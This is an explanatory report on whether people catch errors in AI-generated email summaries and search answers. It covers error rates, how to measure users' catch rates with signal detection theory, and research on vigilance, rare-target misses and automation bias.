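# Whether users catch errors in AI summaries and retrieved information

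## The assumption that users will catch mistakes

AI assistants in email programs, search engines and office software summarise people's messages, meetings and documents, and answer questions using web pages and files. The language models behind these assistants make mistakes, and the companies that sell them ask users to check the results. Experiments can show whether users manage to do so.

A manager at a small firm might return from leave to a thread of 23 emails about the lease on the firm's new office. The landlord's agent first asked for the signed lease by 12 June, but moved the deadline to 5 June in the seventeenth email, and everyone agreed. The four-line AI summary at the top of the thread says the lease is due on 12 June. Having read none of the emails, the manager would see nothing odd in the summary and move on.

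The case is invented, but ordinary Gmail features could carry such an error into a reminder. Google's help page *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* describes a "Remind me" button beside any task with a deadline. One click sets a reminder that appears at the top of the inbox when the date arrives, which in this case would be a week too late. The manager can edit the date but has no reason to.

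The usual assumption is that this manager would notice the error, because users took part in the correspondence or sat in the meeting and know the material better than any model does. That is true in some cases, and a manager who had negotiated the new date would have spotted the error immediately. But people often want a summary because they have not read the original, and then they lack the knowledge to spot the mistake. For answers drawn from the web, the assumption is only that users can check the links beside the answer, even if they do not know the subject.

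### Where products rest on it

AI companies have built the assumption that users will catch mistakes into their notices, feedback buttons and contracts. Google prints "AI responses may include mistakes" under its AI search answers, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out. Google also warns that Gmail's AI features may suggest inaccurate information, and asks anyone who notices an error in a summary to click "Bad suggestion". The button only collects errors that users notice, so a low number of complaints could mean either that the product is good or that readers are inattentive.

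Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individuals must evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it, and should not treat it as a sole source of truth. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* makes the business customer "solely responsible" for that evaluation. Microsoft acknowledges in the terms for its assistant Copilot that Copilot can make mistakes and that its sources may be unreliable. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* quotes terms that told users to "Use Copilot at your own risk" and described the product as being for entertainment only. Microsoft has agreed that the entertainment wording needs to change.

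A cautious reading of the notices calls for checking, but marketing suggests that users can skip it. Google's launch post, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, promised "answers without the digging". Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search*, a help page for the feature that answers questions about a user's whole inbox, is more explicit, saying that the feature "eliminates the need to review individual messages". A user who takes that claim at face value will not do the checking.

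Google has also defended the assumption in court. On 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, a Munich regional court issued a preliminary injunction over AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. The overviews had falsely tied two publishers to scams. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google argued users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI output blindly. The judges rejected this argument because an overview is understandable on its own and the feature would lose much of its benefit if people generally regarded it as unreliable. The ruling is not final, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google would appeal.

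The court was deciding who was responsible for a false statement, and it did not study readers. Still, its point about benefit applies well beyond German law. A summary saves time to the extent that readers don't consult the source, so each check reduces the time saved.

### The spread of email summaries

Gmail users at first had to ask for a summary. In May 2025, Google began automatically placing summaries at the top of longer English threads in its mobile app for paying customers (*New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app*, 2025). In January 2026, it began offering thread summaries for free in the United States.

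The worldwide release followed in June. Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026) reported summaries on a free account in India and cited an updated Google support page, which listed them as available in eight languages to free, paid and business accounts worldwide. This is consistent with Google's (2026) announcement on 10 November, which described thread summaries as already available to consumer accounts and extended them to all adult users of Workspace, its suite for companies and schools. The feature is on by default, and Google allowed up to 15 days for it to reach everyone.

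Whether summaries are on by default depends on the region. They rely on a group of settings that Google calls smart features. An earlier Google help page, *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*, lists the Workspace part of these settings as off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) gave the same exceptions in November. Elsewhere, a person who wants no summaries must switch off all the smart features, and loses AI-assisted writing and proofreading with them.

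Google says Gmail has 3 billion users. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail ‘AI Summaries’ to 1B+ Users Worldwide* (2026) estimated from the supported languages that the AI summaries could be relevant to about half of them. Neither figure measures how many people read the summaries, but even a small fraction would be a very large group, most of whom have had no training in checking AI output.

### Kinds of error

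A *hallucination* is a statement by an AI model that is false or that its source does not support. The term does not cover omissions, an important class of failure that can also make a summary misleading. The table sorts the errors by what went wrong, with examples from the lease thread.

| Kind of error | Example | What a reader can see in the summary alone |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The summary has 12 June; the parties settled on 5 June | Nothing, unless the reader knows the date |
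| Fabrication | The summary includes a £2,000 deposit that nobody in the thread mentions | Nothing, if the sum is plausible |
| Omission | The agent made the lease conditional on insurance; the summary leaves this out | Nothing |
| Changed emphasis | Paint colours come first and the deadline last | Very little, since every statement is true |
| Wrong attribution | The summary credits the landlord with a promise that the manager's colleague made | Nothing, unless the promise is out of character |
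| Answer about an unread file | The assistant fails to open the attached floor plan and describes a typical office | Sometimes a lack of detail that only the file could supply |

Most of the right-hand column is empty because a reader can spot an error from the summary alone only if the summary contradicts itself (a meeting on 31 June) or something the reader already knows. To catch any other error, the reader has to compare the summary with the source, which takes much more work for some errors than for others. The manager can check a date by finding one passage, but finding an omission means reading the whole thread, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

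Several of these errors have been documented in search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports an overview that contradicted its cited pages by stating that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, when those pages described a flyby. Another overview listed tickets for the Coachella festival on sale at a vendor that none of its cited pages named. In the Munich case, the model wrongly attributed the conduct of disreputable companies to two publishers unconnected to them.

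### How often the errors occur

*Prevalence* is the share of outputs that contain an error. Published figures for AI answers vary widely, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

Xu and colleagues put 55,393 trending queries to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. A language model split the overviews into single factual claims, 98,020 in all, and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. Two people then rechecked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98. By this method 11.0% of the claims, about one in nine, lacked support. For 7.0% no cited page mentioned the matter at all. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages conflicted with one another. (The study's label for the first group is "Omitted", which is nearly the reverse of an omission as defined above: the claim is in the overview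 and missing from the source.)

An unsupported claim may still be true, and some of these claims probably had support the researchers could not see. They did not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, although overviews often cite them. If every unsupported claim in an overview that cited such a platform were actually supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts in Google's overviews also counted as unsupported when the figures on a cited page changed before the crawler reached it.

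The results are worse for whole overviews, though, which are what people read. Overviews averaged about 13 claims, and only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about a quarter of overviews would have none. The actual share is higher, so unsupported claims evidently cluster in certain overviews, including 205 in which fewer than half of the claims had support.

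The startup Oumi tested whether the answers in Google's AI Overviews were correct. For the New York Times, it ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, in two rounds. The Decoder reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October, with Google's Gemini 2 model, and 91% in February, with Gemini 3. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports Google's objection that the benchmark itself contains wrong data, which would make the exact percentages less reliable.

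Accuracy rose between the two rounds, but answers matched their sources less well. With Gemini 2, the cited sources did not support 37% of the correct answers. With Gemini 3, The Decoder reports, that figure was 56%. This weakens the idea that users can check answers simply by following the links. A reader who opens the sources of a correct answer will often find nothing there to confirm it, and may therefore reject it.

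Human judges have produced higher figures for news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had journalists grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing faults in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. They applied editorial standards, so the problems they counted included missing context and opinion presented as fact. The answers date from mid-2025, and the models have changed since.

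None of these rates can be used as the error rate for email summaries. More than half of the queries that Xu and colleagues used were about sport, and the facts were public ones that may have appeared many times in a model's training data, whereas the date of a lease exists only in the thread. A thread summary also has a single closed source, which should help, while a search overview draws on a median of eight references. But email has its own sources of error, such as superseded dates, old messages quoted under new ones, and a "yes, fine" that answers only one of three questions. Questions about a whole inbox fall somewhere between search overviews and thread summaries, because Gmail must first find the relevant messages and may miss the one that matters.

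The method does not work for email either. Xu and colleagues checked the claims that each overview made, so they could not count what it left out, and in email a missing condition may well be the most harmful error. Outsiders also cannot sample private inboxes as they can trending searches. The true rate for email could be higher or lower than one claim in nine.

### What a catch requires

Xu and colleagues studied the overviews but not their readers, and they list what users do with the errors as an open question. For the manager to catch the wrong date and avoid the damage, five things have to happen in order.

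1. The manager reads the summary attentively enough to take in the date.
2. Something makes the manager suspect it.
3. The manager opens the thread.
4. The manager finds the passage that settles the matter and recognises the discrepancy.
5. The manager acts on it, by correcting the reminder and signing by 5 June.

Users have few cues that an answer is wrong. The children's advocacy group Common Sense found that Google's AI search features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). The quality of the cited sites is not much of a guide either. In Xu and colleagues' data, it had almost no correlation (about 0.05) with the share of supported claims. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes may make readers more cautious in general, but it applies equally to every sentence, so it cannot help them find the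 faulty one.

People also open sources less often when an answer appears above them. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Not all of those clicks would have been checks, since many people already had what they came for, but readers who never open a page cannot compare the answer with it.

The fourth step is harder than it looks. If the manager opens the lease thread, the first message gives the date as 12 June, in the agent's own words, so a quick check would make the wrong date look right. The manager would have to read as far as the seventeenth message to find the change.

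Because each step depends on the one before, the losses multiply. Suppose readers get through each of the first four steps 80% of the time. They then recognise 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the errors. If they become suspicious in only 10% of cases, they recognise just over 6%, even if they always open the source when suspicious and still get through the other two steps 80% of the time. An excellent link to the source therefore does little for people who have no reason to click on it.

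Only a reader who already knows the right date can recognise a wrong one without first becoming suspicious and checking the source. The confidence that people will catch errors in their own material depends on this knowledge, which people lack if they have not read the thread or have forgotten it.

The *catch rate* is the share of erroneous outputs in which the user recognises the error. It covers the chain only as far as the fourth step, so it includes errors that the user recognises but does nothing about. A *false alarm* is a correct statement that the user rejects as wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting an AI output that is wrong.

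Some invented figures show how these quantities work together. The manager reads 200 one-line summaries in a month, and 20 of them are wrong, a prevalence of 10%. The manager recognises 6 of the 20, so the catch rate is 30%. The manager also rejects 9 of the 180 correct summaries, which makes nine false alarms. In general, the share of all outputs that are wrong and get past the user is

prevalence × (1 − catch rate),

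which here is 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%. Of the 185 summaries that the manager accepts, 14 are wrong, about 7.6%. A month of checking has brought the error rate down from 10% to 7.6%, and 9 of the manager's 15 objections were mistaken.

A catch rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, which is how often users reject correct information. Someone who rejected every summary would have a catch rate of 100% but would also reject every accurate summary. Researchers therefore measure how well a person distinguishes wrong statements from right ones (sensitivity, or d′) separately from how much evidence that person needs before calling a statement wrong (the criterion).

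## How to measure whether users catch errors

To measure a catch rate, researchers show people a set of AI outputs, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones each person recognises. Most of the choices researchers make in setting up the study raise or lower the result. If they plant many obvious errors and tell people to look for them, the catch rate will be high, but it will be a poor guide to how well people catch errors in their ordinary work.

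### Choosing the kinds of error

Contradictions and fabrications are the easiest errors to study because a participant can point to the faulty phrase. Omissions are harder to study because there is no phrase to point to, and researchers must decide beforehand which missing facts matter. A study that leaves omissions out will probably overstate the catch rate for real summaries. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial test they are developing to measure how well people work with AI. They plant both unsupported additions and omissions because earlier studies found both to be common in machine-written summaries.

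Planted errors should also resemble the ones current models make. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucinations, found that modern models rarely make grammatical mistakes but often name the wrong person, thing or action. A clumsy planted sentence would therefore give participants a clue that real errors lack.

The size of an error also affects whether users catch it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered some of the scores an AI system had given teaching videos on a scale of 1 to 5, then had 12 people with teaching experience review the scores. The reviewers caught 29% of the errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out. An average catch rate depends on the mix of errors, so a product team should report the rate for each kind of error separately.

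### Planted and natural errors

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for hallucination-detecting software, distinguishes errors by their origin, and the distinction works equally well for studies of people. Natural errors come from a model's ordinary output. They are the closest to what users encounter, but researchers have little control over them and have to check many outputs to find enough. Researchers also overlook some, probably the hard ones that users miss too, so the measured catch rate is too high. A user who catches an error that the researchers missed is recorded as raising a false alarm.

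Researchers can also induce errors, for example by withholding text that the model needs to answer a question. The model then makes the mistakes itself, but the sample contains too many errors caused by missing text.

Planting errors is the best method for comparing two interfaces, because researchers know the right answer and can show every participant the same error. But planted errors may be unrealistic. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found that artificial errors did not match the ones that summarisation models of the time made. Those models are long out of date, but planted errors could still be unrealistic if researchers don't first study the errors the product really makes.

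Quality control can also bias the result. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but discarded eight, because the experts disagreed about the right answer or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The remaining 26 can be marked fairly, but discarding the others removed some of the hardest cases, so the catch rate is probably higher than it would have been for all 34.

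To plant errors, Peh and colleagues use code that inserts them after the model has replied. When they had instructed a model to state a falsehood about a participant's materials, it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the planted error. Researchers can also leave the output alone and change the source, as *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) did to test detection software. Removing an argument from the source turned the model's mention of it into a hallucination, and adding one created an omission. For the lease thread, researchers could take an accurate summary that gives 12 June and then add an email that moves the deadline, which keeps the summary in the model's own wording. This method does not work with participants' own mail, which they may remember and which researchers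 should not alter.

### How many errors to show

If 4% of a product's summaries are seriously wrong, researchers need about 1,000 summaries to get 40 errors. Most studies avoid needing so many by including a higher proportion of errors. Dong and colleagues altered 28% of their scores. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) describes an even split of truths and lies as "ubiquitous" in research on lie detection.

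Putting errors in more of the summaries gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate for the same money, but it almost certainly inflates that rate. Participants who have already found three errors will read the next summary more warily, and people are worse at detecting rare things, as the next section explains.

Even a perfectly rational reader would behave differently. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, β*, which is how many times likelier the reader's evidence must be if the output is wrong than if it is right before rejecting it pays off:

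β* = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (value of accepting a correct output + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

Suppose the values and costs balance, so that only the first fraction matters. When half the outputs are wrong, β* is 1, and the reader should reject anything that looks more likely wrong than right. When 4% are wrong, β* is 0.96 ÷ 0.04, or 24, and the same reader should accept most doubtful statements. Being suspicious enough to do well in a study with many errors would therefore waste a user's time at work.

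One remedy is to spread the errors over more people. If 40 participants each read 25 summaries, one of which contains a planted error, the prevalence is 4% and nobody has seen a planted error before reaching theirs. The drawback is the cost of recruiting 40 people to get 40 observations.

### Whether to tell people to look

Researchers can tell participants to find errors, warn them that the AI may be wrong, or give them an ordinary task, such as replying to an email, without mentioning errors. Telling participants to find errors shows what they can find when they try. This is useful for testing whether an interface makes errors findable, but it cannot show whether users would have suspected an error without being prompted.

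The best evidence on this choice comes from studies of phishing. In a role-play experiment, *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people managed 50 emails, and only half of them knew that the study was about phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. They were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, not just more willing to call an email fraudulent. Informing participants therefore changes their sensitivity as well as their caution, which makes the effect harder to correct for afterwards. *The design of phishing studies*, which reports the same comparison, treats the difference between the groups as a limit on how far such results generalise.

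*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. This suggests that a comparison of two interfaces can hold up even if participants know its purpose. The catch rates themselves could still be inflated, because an instruction could raise the rate by 20 points in both groups and leave the difference between them unchanged.

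A warning doesn't make people thoroughly sceptical either. According to IAI's *When to believe lies*, participants in lie-detection experiments believed more often than they doubted, even after a warning, and averaged 54% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hakim (2020) suggests that the gold standard for measuring everyday behaviour in response to phishing is perhaps to send a fake email to people at home or at work who do not know that the study is about phishing. The equivalent here would be to plant errors in a working email product. A false deadline could do real harm, so researchers would have to use harmless errors. Users may notice these but not bother to report them, which could make the measured catch rate too low.

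Dong and colleagues told reviewers that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but did not mention the planted errors. The reviewers caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They had already scored every video themselves and had to rate their agreement with each AI score. Someone who reads a summary in place of the thread has neither advantage, and would probably catch well under 44% of errors.

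The choice of participants can also distort the measured catch rate. Online studies often discard careless respondents, but *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) warns that this may remove people who belong in the sample. Inattentive people also use email, so a study that excludes them will overstate the catch rate. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cautions that paid online workers may make little effort and may not represent a system's real users. Researchers can report the results with and without the careless respondents.

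### Recording each step

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, recommends measuring scepticism, attempted checks, successful checks and reliance separately. A single catch rate does not show where users fail. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review's main table measured reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism.

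For a summary tool, four records are enough:

- **Suspicion.** This is the hardest to capture, because asking "does anything look wrong?" creates the suspicion it is meant to measure. Researchers can offer a flag button throughout, or ask after the task.
- **Source opening.** Software can log the click and how far the user scrolled.
- **Recognition.** Participants should identify the wrong statement and give the right one. Otherwise a lucky rejection counts as a catch.
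- **Correction.** This is what the participant finally sends or saves, such as the date in the reminder.

The log should also show whether participants used another AI tool. When Peh and colleagues gave a model a faulty draft together with its source, the model corrected every error in all 15 runs. A participant who pasted both into a chatbot could get a perfect score without noticing any errors.

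Users can recognize an error without correcting anything. In the study by Dong and colleagues, reviewers revised their own scores in 21% of 312 judgements on planted errors and in 17% of 960 judgements on correct scores. These similar rates do not show that the reviewers missed the errors or gave in to the AI, because a reviewer whose own score was already right had no reason to change it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, found that some users hesitated over planted misinformation but then accepted it.

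Separate records let researchers calculate the whole chain. In an invented example, users suspect 30% of the errors, open the source for half of those, and recognise the mistake in 80% of the cases in which they open it:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12

The catch rate is 12%. If a person receives 1,250 summaries a year and 4% of them (50) have serious errors, that person catches 6 of those 50 and misses 44.

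Telling participants to look for errors can inflate the measured rate. If it made everyone suspicious, the rate with the same numbers would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, more than three times the everyday figure. Some readers will recognise an error from memory without opening anything, and researchers should count those catches separately and add them to the total.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Many studies report accuracy, the share of all judgements that were right. Levine, a researcher on deception, and a colleague, Park, showed in 2001 that accuracy in lie detection depends directly on the proportion of lies. For AI outputs the same relationship is

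accuracy = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false alarm rate).

When errors are rare, the second term far outweighs the first. In the invented example below, two groups each judge 200 summaries, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Correct summaries rejected, of 180 | 18 | 6 |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 10% |
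| False alarm rate | 10% | 3.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 0.55 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.38 | 1.56 |

The two groups are equally accurate, but Group A catches seven times as many errors. Someone who accepted every summary without reading it would be right 90% of the time, which is more often than either group.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose as a framework for studying how people detect AI errors. The theory assumes that each statement gives the reader some amount of evidence that it is wrong, and that the reader objects once the evidence passes a threshold. With the catch rate as the hit rate, the formulas are

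d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. For Group A, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.81 when calculated from the unrounded values. A d′ of zero means that the reader cannot tell wrong statements from right ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls a positive c conservative, which here means that the reader lets doubtful statements through.

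The manager in the previous section caught 6 of 20 errors and rejected 9 of 180 correct summaries, so d′ is 1.12 and c is 1.08. Suppose a warning lowered c to zero without changing d′. The manager would then catch about 14 of the 20 errors but also reject about 52 correct summaries. The catch rate would rise from 30% to 71%, but the manager would be no better at telling correct summaries from incorrect ones. Peh and colleagues put true but surprising statements beside the planted errors and score both, to avoid mistaking this kind of change for better error detection.

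The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual fix, which Peh and colleagues recommend, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of correct and of wrong statements. It works poorly when correct outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones. A reader who accepted all 200 summaries would get a d′ of about 0.8 despite showing no ability to detect errors. Collecting more errors and reporting the two raw rates alongside d′ and c is safer.

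### How many errors a study needs

Small studies measure catch rates imprecisely. If participants catch 12 of 40 errors, the catch rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 45%. If they catch 18 of 40 with a new interface, the rate rises by 15 percentage points, but the interval for that difference runs from roughly −6 to +36 points, so the new interface could even be worse. Estimating a single catch rate to within about five points either way takes around 320 errors.

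These calculations assume independent observations. Forty errors shown to four people give less information than one error shown to each of forty people, because a careless person tends to miss several. Similarly, an unusually easy error raises everyone's score. Dong and colleagues collected 312 judgements on planted errors from only 12 people and 12 videos. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole videos, which accounts for correlation between judgements of the same video but not for differences between reviewers.

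### Why confidence and trust ratings are no substitute

People who miss an error do not know they have missed it, so they may be just as confident as people who read a correct summary. Asking users how confident they are, or how much they trust the assistant, may therefore not reveal missed errors, though it is much easier than planting errors in summaries.

People's trust in AI can change without affecting whether they catch errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which an intervention lowered people's general trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. In another experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people found searching with a language model more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate.

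Reports of checking have a similar weakness. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many people said they checked the output, for example against other online sources. The survey cannot show how many errors these checks found, and people may be more likely to remember the times they checked than the many times they did not.

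### What current measures of overreliance lack

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a position paper by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), argues that the usual measures of overreliance were designed for simpler systems. In a typical older experiment, an AI recommends one answer and a person accepts or rejects it. Researchers count how often the two agree, how often the person switches to the AI's answer, or how far the person's numerical estimate moves towards the AI's. Agreement alone does not show reliance, since the person may have reached the same answer independently. The other two measures require the person to have an initial answer, and a manager who has not read the thread being summarised does not have one.

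Ibrahim and colleagues identify three features of language models that these measures handle badly. A conversation has no single moment when the user decides, so reliance can build up over several turns. An answer can be partly right, and a user may accept one claim and reject another. People also use the same model for tasks with very different standards of success, including personal advice, where there may be no correct answer. This last problem matters least for email summaries, because researchers can check them against a source. Partial correctness matters a lot, because a user can correct a misspelt name and leave the wrong deadline beside it. Researchers should therefore measure whether users catch errors in each claim as well as in each summary.

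The paper proposes tracking users' reliance on the AI across turns and measuring how much they edit its text before using it. It also recommends recording follow-up questions and clicks on sources, and running controlled studies with planted errors to compare how often people rely on outputs with how often those outputs are correct. These measures are all practical for a summary tool.

Another proposal is to judge reliance by whether users achieve what they wanted. This is less suitable as a measure of catching errors, because a manager who believed the wrong date but happened to sign the lease early would count as a success. Outcomes are still worth recording because they show which missed errors did harm.

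Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that measurement will still be necessary as models improve, because the remaining errors may be more convincing. That could lower the catch rate, but users could still miss fewer errors if errors became rarer. If prevalence dropped from 4% to 1% and the catch rate fell from 12% to 5%, the person with 1,250 summaries a year would miss about 12 serious errors, down from 44. A team that changes its model therefore has to measure both prevalence and the catch rate again.

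## Why people who monitor reliable machines miss failures

People who monitor a machine that works well nearly all the time tend to miss its rare failures. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have documented this since the 1940s in radar operators, pilots and many students. Their experiments used clock hands, gauges and pictures of cluttered objects, so only some of the results apply to a person reading an email summary.

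### Long watches

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth built a simple version of the job. A pointer moved round a blank dial one step per second, with 100 steps to the circle. Twelve times in each half hour, or about once every 150 steps, it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had eight seconds to press a key. Each session lasted two hours.

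Observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three half hours. This tendency to detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on is called the *vigilance decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of such experiments, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

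Psychologists disagree about the cause. According to the overload account, which Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews set out in 2008, watching for rare signals is hard mental work that uses up attention faster than the observer can restore it. Observers do rate long watches as demanding and stressful. According to the underload account, which Robertson, Manly and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the job is so monotonous that attention drifts and the observer carries on automatically. In their test, people see a stream of digits and press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. People who pressed for the 3 more often also had more everyday lapses of attention, as reported by themselves or a relative.

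The evidence doesn't settle whether underload or overload explains the missed signals. A telephone call gives an observer little rest, so its benefit fits underload better. But in a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, summarised by Klein and Feltmate, See and colleagues found that observers generally became less sensitive during a watch. In some kinds of task, the loss was much greater when events came faster, which fits overload. Klein and Feltmate doubt that sensitivity falls so widely, because false alarms are so rare in these experiments that d′, the measure of sensitivity, is hard to estimate. An observer who stops looking for a few minutes also catches fewer signals and raises fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a real loss of sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion.

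The dispute has practical consequences, because an overloaded reader needs less to do and an underloaded one needs more.

### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even in short sessions. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had observers look for a tool among other objects in cluttered displays, somewhat like the images that airport baggage screeners see. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that observers who repeatedly answer "no tool" correctly give up each search sooner, until they stop too early to find a tool that is there.

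Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff proposed that many of these observers had noticed the tool, but too late to stop themselves pressing the "no" key. They ran a similar search with 20 people and gave half of them an extra key that reversed their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools missed.

| Displays with a tool | Wolfe and colleagues | Fleck and Mitroff, no correction key | Correction key, first answers | Correction key, after corrections |
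|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% (Wolfe) or 2% (Fleck) | 30% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People with the key made the same hasty mistakes as everyone else but then corrected most of them. About 94% of their corrections fixed a miss. After corrections, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect, but the estimates are rough because each group had ten people and each person had 20 rare tools to find.

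Haste explains only part of the misses. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe gave a correction key to people searching more realistic images of luggage, and the searchers still missed rare targets more often. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hurried key presses could explain the misses of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while the students in their study spent under three. Rarity does seem to affect radiologists, however. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found that mammographers missed far more of the same cancers in routine screening than in a session where half the cases were positive.

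The effect is even larger for extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common targets were different objects, so some of the gap could be because the common ones were easier to see.

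Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80 in the criterion), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change (a difference of 0.13 in sensitivity). Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true effect on the criterion may be somewhat smaller.

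The criterion shifted further when researchers told people after every answer whether it was right. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) cut the share of displays with a target from 80% to 20%. The 106 participants who got this feedback missed more targets, while the 98 who didn't showed no reliable increase in misses but raised more false alarms. A large online study of skin-lesion images, *How one block of trials influences the next*, also found the usual prevalence effect only when participants got feedback.

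The likely reason is that repeated feedback of "correct, nothing there" teaches people that targets are rare, whereas people who get no feedback may suspect they are missing some. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found the effect, but they had told people before each set of displays whether targets would be common or rare. People's beliefs about the error rate may therefore matter more than the rate itself.

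### Following a machine that is usually right

The observers in these experiments had no help. Having help that is usually good, as a person with an AI summary does, creates further ways to fail. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for information oneself.

*Automation*, a final report to NASA by Skitka, describes the best-known experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button as they passed each point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

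Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

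Skitka calls the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. Both terms refer to what the person does. Overlooking a condition because the summary left it out is an omission error, and setting a reminder for a false date is a commission error.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid was right. Evaluators who looked only at these totals would have recommended the aid without noticing the new kinds of error that came with it.

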